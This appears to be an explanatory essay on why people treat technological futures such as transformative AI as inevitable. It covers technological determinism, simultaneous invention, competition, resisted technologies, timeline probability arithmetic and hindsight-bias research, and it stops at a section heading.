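# Why People Treat Technological Futures as Inevitable, and What This Does to Forecasts of Transformative AI

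## What does it mean to call a technological future inevitable?

An inevitability claim is a statement that some future will happen whatever people choose. This is stronger than calling the future likely, because a likely event may not happen and people may be able to prevent it. Inventors, investors and critics have made inevitability claims about many technologies, and in the 2020s many of these claims are about artificial intelligence (AI). Psychologists have found several ways in which people become more certain of an outcome than their evidence justifies. These findings alone don't show that forecasts of advanced AI are distorted, since a confident forecast can also be right.

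Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, provides an example. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote of powerful AI that "Its creation was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

- powerful AI is possible;
- it will exist eventually;
- it will exist soon;
- nobody can stop it;
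- its effects on society are fixed.

Only the last two claims on the list are strictly about inevitability; the others are about feasibility and probability. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the next.

### From "possible" to "fixed"

Evidence from physics, engineering or, best of all, a prototype can show that a machine is possible, but not whether anybody will pay to finish it or whether a war or a ban will end the effort first. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish a "strong" view that AI is bound to transform society from a "weak" view that it probably will. In their account, even someone who only expects human-level AI has to argue that intelligence without biology is feasible and recognisable, that history will go on working roughly as it has, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who holds the strong view has to be certain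 of all of this.

If three independent conditions each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The list of conditions is open to challenge, though, because exponential growth seems necessary only for the machine to arrive soon. Slower progress could produce the same machine later.

A claim that AI will arrive soon needs evidence about speed. Amodei's evidence is that AI systems have improved predictably for a decade as companies have added computing power and training. Even so, he says only that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and allows that it could be considerably further off. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival company OpenAI, hedged similarly in February 2026. *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) reports his warning that such timelines remain uncertain. A forecast of superintelligence,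 meaning AI far beyond human ability, within three years is bold, but it is not a claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

Amodei was firmer in January 2026 about whether anyone can stop AI, calling the idea of stopping or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argued that if one company holds back, others will build the same system nearly as fast, and if every democratic country holds back, authoritarian ones will carry on. Eight months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, still described a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation to limit the pace. Amodei could change position on speed and still believe that powerful AI will exist, because how fast it should develop is a separate question from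 whether it will exist.

Altman and Elon Musk backed the September proposal, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for pacing, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026). *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media attacked it. This opposition is good evidence that slowing AI is politically hard, but it cannot show that choices make no difference, because opposing a slowdown is itself a choice.

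Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found talk of inevitability throughout six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA told senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle", since anyone can obtain the published algorithms and send software across the world. This supports the view that nobody can withdraw existing AI, but governments might still be able to limit the next generation, which needs large numbers of advanced chips. Amodei favours export controls on chips for that reason. Leach also finds it contradictory that industry witnesses described AI as inevitable, yet so fragile that strict rules would stall it. The witnesses could reply that American rules would stall American companies while the rest of the world continued, but they would need evidence for that claim about other countries' choices.

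On AI's effects on society, Amodei rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. People who deny inevitability can be just as unclear about which meaning they have in mind. The technology critic Dave Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", and argued that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. His argument is a good reason to think the effects of AI are not fixed, but it has little bearing on whether powerful AI will exist.

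### Technological determinism

The older doctrine of technological determinism combines the belief that nobody can stop a technology with the belief that its effects are fixed. In its strong form, it holds that technology develops by its own internal logic and determines how society changes. The term probably goes back to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929).

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits the doctrine with drawing attention to hard limits, such as energy, that any future AI will face, and with helping to map the likely paths of progress. But the doctrine understates how much institutions and interests steer a technology. Since the 1980s, a rival school called the social shaping of technology has argued that engineers and funders make choices at every stage, both in designing devices and in directing research. The two positions are partly compatible, because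 physics can rule out many futures without determining which of the remaining ones will happen.

Deterministic language does not always come with a deterministic argument. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays that Altman and Amodei published in 2024. Altman describes the history of computing as people learning to "melt sand" and turn it into chips that run AI. On the paper's reading, starting the story with sand makes AI appear to unfold naturally from raw material and hides the decisions people made along the way. This is plausible as a reading of Altman's wording, but he also writes that "human will" paves the path, which means people could choose a different one.

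Critics of AI, as well as its promoters, can treat its future as inevitable. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) attributes this habit to people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, to "accelerationists" who reject regulation, and to some academic critics who regard reform as futile. The description fits the first group least well, because campaigners who demand central control of AI must think that control is possible.

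### Terms used in AI forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, but companies define it differently. OpenAI's definition, which Leach quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Google's refers to the cognitive abilities of the brain. A system might meet one definition years before the other. By 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood's list of dated predictions.

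Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects rather than its skills. A comment on *Broad Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some possible markers: AI that could take over from humanity, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

The singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, driven by superhuman AI, becomes too fast to foresee. Its adherents traditionally credit the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, but Fisher and Severini point out that the historian Henry Adams wrote about accelerating technological progress in similar terms as early as 1904. People sometimes use the word loosely. In July 2026, for example, Altman said that we are already "in the singularity", which Riemer and Peter (2026)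 dispute in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

Take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and forecasters describe it by its speed. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive.

### Terms used in probability

A timeline is most useful when it gives a probability for each date. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

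| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| 2029 | 11% | 36% |
| 2030 | 8% | 44% |
| 2031 | 7% | 51% |
| Later or never | 49% | – |

The most likely year is 2028. The median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is 2031. A forecaster with these beliefs could truthfully tell a journalist that 2028 is the most likely year while thinking it 85% likely that AGI will arrive in another year or never. A forecaster who gives AGI less than a 50% chance of ever arriving has no median year.

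The complement of an event is the event not happening. If a forecaster gives "AGI by the end of 2031" a probability of 51%, its complement must have a probability of 49%. The forecaster could unpack the complement by splitting it into specific cases, such as a technical plateau, a shortage of chips or money, a war or a treaty, and judging the probability of each. If the cases do not overlap and their probabilities add up to 70%, at least one of the forecaster's judgements is wrong.

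A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else occurs. Amodei makes one: if the exponential trend in AI continues, which is "not certain", AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. To turn this into an overall forecast, one has to weigh the cases:

P(AI) = P(AI if the trend continues) × P(trend continues) + P(AI if it stops) × P(trend stops)

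Suppose the chance of transformative AI is 95% if the trend continues and 30% if it stops, and the trend has a 70% chance of continuing. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or about 76%. Repeating the 95% without its condition overstates the forecast.

Conditional forecasts also show the difference between "likely" and "inevitable". A forecaster might put AGI by 2040 at 95% mainly because a treaty against it seems very unlikely, but at 30% if governments signed and enforced one. Calling an outcome inevitable means claiming that its probability would stay close to 100% under every policy people could choose.

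Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance, about ninety of them happen.

### Three tests of a confident forecast

High confidence is not by itself a sign of bias. Astronomers, for example, are justifiably almost certain about the date of the next eclipse. Three tests help to distinguish justified confidence from biased confidence.

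A forecaster's probabilities should be consistent however a question is worded, so the answers to "Will it happen by 2040?" and "Will it fail to happen by 2040?" should add up to 100%. AI surveys may do badly on this test. A comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a survey result that changed 750,000-fold depending on how the question was asked, though this is a second-hand report of an extreme case. Inconsistent answers show that something is wrong, but not whether the true figure is higher or lower.

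**Do events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply?** One surprise proves little unless the forecaster claimed certainty. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have to be judged on nearer-term questions, such as how fast computing power will grow. They can be wrong in either direction. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives less weight to 2022 estimates by "superforecasters", people with a strong record on near-term political questions, partly because their forecasts of computing power were badly wrong.

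**Do the probabilities move with evidence?** The same discussion includes a suspicion that technology executives always predict breakthroughs the same number of years away. The record is mixed. Lockwood lists Altman's September 2024 prediction that superintelligence was "a few thousand days" off, which points to about 2030 or later. By February 2026 Altman was speaking of 2028, so his date had moved earlier. Amodei spoke in late 2024 of "as early as 2026" and in January 2026 of perhaps one or two years, so his predicted wait had hardly changed. But a receding date does not prove bias. If a breakthrough has the same 10% chance every year, a reasonable forecaster will keep predicting an expected wait of ten years. Forecasters are at fault when they remain just as sure after a confident prediction has failed.

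### Horizon bias

*How to Think about Progress* (2024), by the philosophers Nicholas Agar and Dan Weijers and the editor Stuart Whatley, defines "horizon bias" as the tendency to believe that whatever we can envisage doing with technology is close at hand. Agar and Whatley's version for interest.co.nz refers instead to whatever "experts" can envisage. Agar thinks the bias matters most in people with real expertise, according to Project Syndicate's *Nicholas Agar Says More*. Someone who understands a problem can see how a solution would work in principle, and wrongly concludes that it will arrive soon.

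Cancer is the main example. Agar and colleagues write that researchers in the early 1970s expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. In an earlier article for Project Syndicate, Agar describes how Judah Folkman discovered in the 1990s that certain drugs could cut off the blood supply to tumours. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that Folkman would cure cancer in two years. Watson fails the test of moving with evidence, because two years later he admitted the mistake and predicted that it would take another two. The best-known drug to come out of the work extends some patients' lives modestly.

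Agar and colleagues attribute the sense of inevitability to selective memory. People remember successes such as the eradication of smallpox and the moon landing, but forget failed promises, such as the new age of freedom that politicians expected from the early internet. This makes technology look more reliable than it was.

This is a reasonable hypothesis with thin support. The evidence consists of historical examples picked after their outcomes were known. It includes no experiment and no count of how often experts' dates prove too early. Examples of predictions that were too late are also easy to find. About two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* describes people repeatedly underestimating the pace of AI progress, and calls this "exponential blindness".

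The hypothesis also fits AI less well than it fits cancer. In *Will Big AI save the world* (UnHerd, 2025), Whatley and Agar treated AGI as a promise that Altman had repeatedly postponed. By September 2026, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, and Amodei was reporting that AI's growing ability to build its own successors had sharply accelerated progress. These developments don't establish when AGI will arrive, but they weaken the comparison with the promised cure for cancer, which has not arrived.

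Horizon bias concerns how soon people expect something to happen, and a person could have it without believing that anything is inevitable. "Inevitability bias" is an umbrella term for several findings, and it likewise isn't the name of a single established effect. The findings are hindsight bias (past outcomes look more foreseeable than they were), the explanation effect (explaining or imagining an outcome makes it seem more probable), the conjunction fallacy (a detailed story seems likelier than a broader event that contains it), neglect of the complement, poor calibration, and anticipatory rationalization (people come to like what they expect to happen). Most of these findings come from research on subjects other than AI.

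## Are some technologies in fact inevitable?

Calling a technology inevitable is not a bias if it would arrive whatever people chose. Sociologists, philosophers and political scientists have given serious reasons for thinking that some technologies are nearly inevitable. Their reasons are much stronger for the claim that a useful technology will eventually exist than for claims about when it will arrive.

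### Simultaneous invention

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a competing design. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), considers such close races common. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880. If Bell had died in childhood, people would probably still have had telephones at about the same time.

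In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at roughly the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are also paying attention to the problem. That attention depends partly on funding and law, so a society can withdraw it.

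Mark Lemley, a law professor, went further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He wrote that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found that separate teams arrived at almost all of them at nearly the same time, and that the exceptions often came from accidents or experimental errors. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published by IPWatchdog, that he had his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt's steam engine and other famous cases. Lemley rejected the critique in *Lemley Responds* (2011). Whoever is right about these cases, they are too few to settle how common simultaneous invention is.

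Long lists of independent discoveries cannot settle whether technologies are inevitable either. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists were not compiled from a full survey of ideas, so they prove only that independent discovery is possible. Clancy finds that it is relatively common for ideas people already know to be important, and less common for the rest. AI research belongs in the first group. Thousands of people work on it, and losing any one of them would make little difference.

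Simultaneous invention shows only that individual inventors are replaceable. Bell and Gray both worked on the telephone in the same country under the same patent law, so a ban on telephones would have stopped them both. It is therefore weak evidence about what governments or whole societies can prevent.

The lists also leave out every technology that nobody built. Suppose 100 inventions are feasible and people make 60 of them, each with at least two inventors. A historian who studies those 60 may conclude that invention is inevitable, even though the other 40 never appeared. Nobody knows the real proportion, because inventions that nobody made leave no patents or rival claimants.

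Many inventions also appeared long after they became possible. The scientific and technological basis for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together. Potter, again quoted in (Roughly) Daily, suspects that waits of this length are common. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a more troubling example, penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

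### Competition

A society that could refuse a technology may still have to adopt it if its neighbours do. Allan Dafoe, who wrote a thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made this argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He argues that each group is free to ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the others have to copy it or lose resources to the adopter. Eventually the technology is everywhere, including among people who never wanted it. In his view, military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that, according to opponents of determinism, technology merely opens.

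Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 17th century until 1868. He says the government brought gunsmiths together, paid them not to make guns, and let the technology be forgotten. This goes too far, since Japanese workshops kept making matchlock guns throughout the period, but Japan did fall far behind the West in weaponry. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon to demand trade. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

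Japan's choice was eventually reversed, which supports Dafoe. But it lasted about 200 years, and people hoping to hold back a dangerous technology would welcome even a much shorter delay.

The argument works only if the technology gives its users an advantage that rivals cannot ignore, and if adopters can exert pressure on those who refuse it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Japan could hold out partly because it was an island. The argument also applies better to centuries than to single decisions. Dafoe observes that scholars who study inventions close up tend to find people making choices, while scholars who compare long periods tend to find patterns that no one chose. He thinks both can be right at their own scale.

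Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, which should leave countries freer to choose which technologies to adopt. But he adds that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics. Even without a war, a government that expects a rival to adopt a technology may adopt it first.

### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) made a broader claim. His technological completion conjecture holds that if scientific and technological effort does not "effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that research funding can change which capabilities come sooner. But general progress in instruments and understanding will eventually make even a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny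 effort is enough, or people will reach the same capability by another route.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere, for example because of a permanent and successful ban. The conjecture therefore assumes that no such ban lasts. Bostrom gives a reason to find this assumption plausible but does not prove it.

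He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anybody will use it, and that the consequences depend on laws, institutions, chance and the order in which technologies arrive. The conjecture also gives no dates, so someone could accept it completely and still have no idea whether AGI will take five years or five hundred.

### Path dependence

Technology is path dependent when early choices make it difficult to change course later. In Dafoe's example, once planners had spread American cities out for cars, it became hard to create dense centres for pedestrians. He thinks many claims of path dependence are overstated, because the path taken was usually the better option from the start.

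Nuclear power is a good counterexample. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, reports that each doubling of nuclear capacity at first cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants because of regulation and public opposition. Engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and costs stopped falling as they normally would. Past decisions therefore partly caused the high price of nuclear power, which now looks like a fact about the technology.

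This matters for any claim that a technology failed "because of cost", and for the form a technology takes. Two societies could both obtain abundant electricity, as Bostrom's conjecture would predict, one from reactors and the other from solar panels.

### Technologies that people resisted

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that restraint in pursuing technologies is common. She writes that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Some have no value. She guesses that concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed research or use of others, despite their substantial economic value. Her list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

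The AI Impacts case studies give figures for some of these. Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention in the climate, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most experiments. In the United States, safety oversight has made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine might have saved more than a month, but drug companies did not do this until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods.

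AI Impacts itself identifies the main weakness in this evidence. The benefits to society were enormous, but it is unclear who could have collected them. A company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. If no single actor stood to gain much, we can learn little from these cases about whether people resist strong temptation.

Grace chose her examples because they fit, much as Ogburn and Thomas did. A few good examples are enough to refute the idea that people pursue every valuable technology as fast as they can, but hers do not refute Bostrom, because most of them are delays. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s but soon resumed them under new rules, and their methods became the basis of the biotechnology industry. Taboos can also collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the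 number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

### Three cases

**Supersonic airliners.** Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and its Soviet rival, the Tu-144, did so for only seven months. Cost was the main obstacle. Concorde burned about three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and only British Airways and Air France flew it commercially. The United States made the economics worse in 1973 by banning civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which closed many of the routes that could have paid for more aircraft. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, and the American company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound. People built supersonic airliners and then stopped using them, so the technology was interrupted rather than prevented.

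**Peaceful nuclear explosions.** American scientists hoped to use nuclear bombs to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas from rock. The United States carried out 27 tests for such purposes between 1961 and 1973. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988, some of them to seal burning gas wells. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nuclear construction as a plausible case of resistance, though the group has not investigated it.

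Law, norms and poor economics all contributed to the end of peaceful nuclear explosions. A 1963 treaty prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, which ruled out most large excavation projects. The gas from the American tests was radioactive, and nobody wanted to buy it. In 1974 India called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion, which made it harder to believe that civilian and military uses could be kept apart. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits both peaceful and military nuclear explosions, and although it has not entered into force, no country has carried out a peaceful one since 1988. Of the three cases, this is the closest to prevention, but it was also the easiest technology to give up, since ordinary explosives and machinery can do most of the same work.

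**Heritable genome editing** changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited with the tool CRISPR, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Law and norms have been the main obstacles, because the editing itself is fairly cheap. Safety concerns strengthen both, because edits can miss their target or reach only some of an embryo's cells. Many couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead, which reduces demand.

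Grace finds this case notable because many countries hold back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks the technology would make them more competitive. But the restraint did not stop the first births, and American start-ups have since raised money for research on embryo editing. The technology is therefore better described as delayed than as prevented.

None of the three technologies offered a quick and decisive advantage over a rival, so they are poor tests of Dafoe's argument. An airline could do without Concorde, and a country that edited embryos would wait decades for the children to grow up. Biological weapons are a harder test, because a state may fear that its enemies have them. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them but secretly continued its research. AI Impacts cites this as its best example of a government doing in secret what others condemn.

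Restraint in the three cases did not depend on a world government either. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that limits on other technologies have not needed a global police state, in reply to people who fear that a long ban on AI progress would need one. This is reassuring about what restraint would require, but those limits were often partial, and a partial limit may not be enough for AI.

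### From "eventually" to "within ten years"

A simple calculation shows how delay and eventual arrival fit together. Suppose that a technology has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in each year, provided that it has not arrived already. The chance that it fails to arrive in one year is 1 − *h*. The chance that it fails to arrive for *T* years in a row is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so:

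P(by year *T*) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

| Chance in each year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |

If the technology has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a forecaster should be fairly confident that it will arrive within a century, but should still bet heavily against it arriving in the next decade. The probability that it arrives within 300 years is above 99%, while the probability for the next ten years is 18%.

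Restraint works by lowering *h*. If *h* is halved from 2% to 1%, arrival becomes more likely than not after about 69 years instead of about 34. If a policy halves *h* for only ten years and then lapses, the chance of arrival within those ten years falls from 18% to 10%, but the chance within 50 years falls only from 64% to 60%. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the extra time. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often skip this question and treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay.

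The formula approaches 100% only because *h* never changes. If *h* starts at 2% and halves every decade, the chance that the technology ever arrives is only about 33%. *h* could fall like this if researchers lost interest, money ran out or a norm against the technology grew stronger. Bostrom's proviso that effort must continue plays a similar role to a constant *h*, but it rules out only a general collapse of research, so researchers could still abandon a single technology.

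The yearly chance can also rise, and 2% is not an estimate for AI. Dafoe notes that some of the main ideas behind neural networks, the type of program current AI depends on, had little effect for a long time because computing power was too expensive. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and somebody was likely to find what worked. On this view, *h* is close to zero for decades and then climbs steeply. If it reaches 20% a year, the chance of arrival within the next ten years is 89%. A confident forecast of early arrival can therefore be reasonable, but it needs evidence that the yearly chance is high now.

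### When confidence in arrival is justified

Forecasters can reasonably be confident that a technology will eventually arrive when it is physically possible, many separate groups want it, those who build it can keep much of the benefit, and no obstacle seems likely to last. To be confident that it will arrive soon, they also need signs of current progress, such as working prototypes, steady improvement and secure funding. Neither simultaneous invention nor the completion conjecture shows that a technology is inevitable in the strict sense. Dafoe's argument shows this only where competition is intense and rivals cannot agree to limit it.

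Competition is the strongest reason to expect powerful AI. Companies and governments believe that AI will give them an advantage, and AI Impacts expects its value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Grace objects that if a system would probably destroy its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. This is correct, but it only deters makers who believe it. A company that thinks the danger is small will continue, and competitors who are less sure may feel obliged to follow.

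The cost of advanced AI is evidence both for and against its inevitability. Only a few organisations can afford to train the most advanced systems, which makes these organisations easier to regulate and dependent on investors. But as chips and methods improve, the same capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, so a limit that applies to a few companies today might later have to apply to thousands.

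The concentrated supply of chips makes restraint more feasible. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply if they agreed. AI Impacts thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better to AI if powerful systems need large facilities and equipment that is easy to track. But it warns that a data centre training a powerful model may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial limits may also help less with AI. The risk from nuclear waste grows roughly with the number of plants, so building fewer plants reduces it, whereas a single AI system might endanger the world.

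## Why does the past look as if it had to happen?

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think that outcome was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. It could help explain why people treat future technologies as inevitable, because most of us learn about technology from histories of inventions that we already know succeeded. The bias is well established, but there is much less evidence that it affects forecasts.

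### Fischhoff's experiments

The historian Georges Florovsky wrote that looking back gives us the impression that events "really could not have happened otherwise". The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff named this tendency "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from the conscious philosophical belief that whatever happens has to happen. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first direct tests of creeping determinism.

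In the main experiment, students in Israel read a description, about 150 words long, of an event they did not know. One was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The others were a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two cases from psychotherapy. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, and this outcome was different for each group, so three of the four groups received a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the description. These were the average answers about the Gurkha war from one set of students:

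| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across all the events and classes of students. In every one, the students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its perceived odds, for example from 1:3 (a 25% probability) to 2:3 (40%). The effect on the odds was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

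Only 2.1% of the students who read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Most still thought events could have gone differently, so creeping determinism is usually weaker than a belief that the outcome was strictly inevitable.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts the students thought were important. The description of the Gurkha war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

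These changes may be reasonable. If you hear that an army won a war, you may sensibly conclude that it was stronger than you had thought. Fischhoff accepted this possibility, but his other experiments are harder to explain in the same way, because students had to estimate how someone who did not know the outcome would answer, and the outcome is not evidence of that. In one, 80 students read an outcome and had to answer as they would have done without knowing it. On average, they gave it a probability 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In another, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not learned the outcome, had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

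Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth found a similar error in people's memories of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not.

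### Memory, foreseeability and inevitability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, divide the bias into three parts:

- distorted memory, when people misremember what they predicted ("I said it would happen");
- foreseeability, when they believe that they could have predicted the outcome ("I knew it would happen");
- inevitability, when they believe that no other outcome was possible ("It had to happen").

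Only the last of these is a belief about how the world works, and it is the most relevant to inevitability claims. Someone could remember expecting smartphones to fail and still believe now that smartphones were bound to succeed.

Researchers disagree about how separate the parts of hindsight bias are. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes them as independent effects that can occur alone or together. Roese and Vohs instead arrange them in layers, because people who think they knew an outcome would happen usually also think it had to happen. They admit the evidence for their scheme is sparse.

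People who are responsible for a bad result may see it as inevitable but not foreseeable. They look for an explanation, which makes the result seem more inevitable, but they also want to avoid blame, which gives them a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen it. The managers of a camera company that ignored digital photography, for example, might sincerely say that the company was bound to fail and that nobody could have known it would.

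According to Roese and Vohs, the sense of inevitability comes mainly from explaining what happened. The better the story, the stronger the bias. A surprising outcome can also strengthen it, but only if people find a satisfying explanation for the surprise. Roese and Vohs draw on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that people accept that the future has many interacting causes and possible outcomes. When they look back, he argued, they focus on the one outcome that occurred and trace a simple chain of causes back from it, which leaves little room for chance.

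### How large is the bias?

Two meta-analyses found a modest hindsight bias. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) analysed 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which they called small, between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. They calculated that the bias would change between 0% and 27% of people's decisions, depending on the conditions.

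Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, analysed 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. If the judgements are normally distributed, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't. The correlation of 0.17 is close to this result, since it is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

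The average may overstate the bias in judgements about the history of technology. Effects in both reviews were especially large for "almanac" questions, such as the distance between two cities, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories. Neither review's average measures the sense of inevitability alone.

Expertise does not reliably protect against this bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less of it among people who knew the subject, but Guilbault and colleagues, who defined expertise more strictly, found no relationship. So there is no good reason to assume that AI researchers are immune when they look back on their own field's history.

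Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) repeated the experiment in which students had to ignore the outcome and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all the study's comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. Two failures do not outweigh nearly a hundred earlier studies, but they suggest that the size of the bias depends heavily on who takes part and what they read.

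### Experts on the missile crisis and the rise of the West

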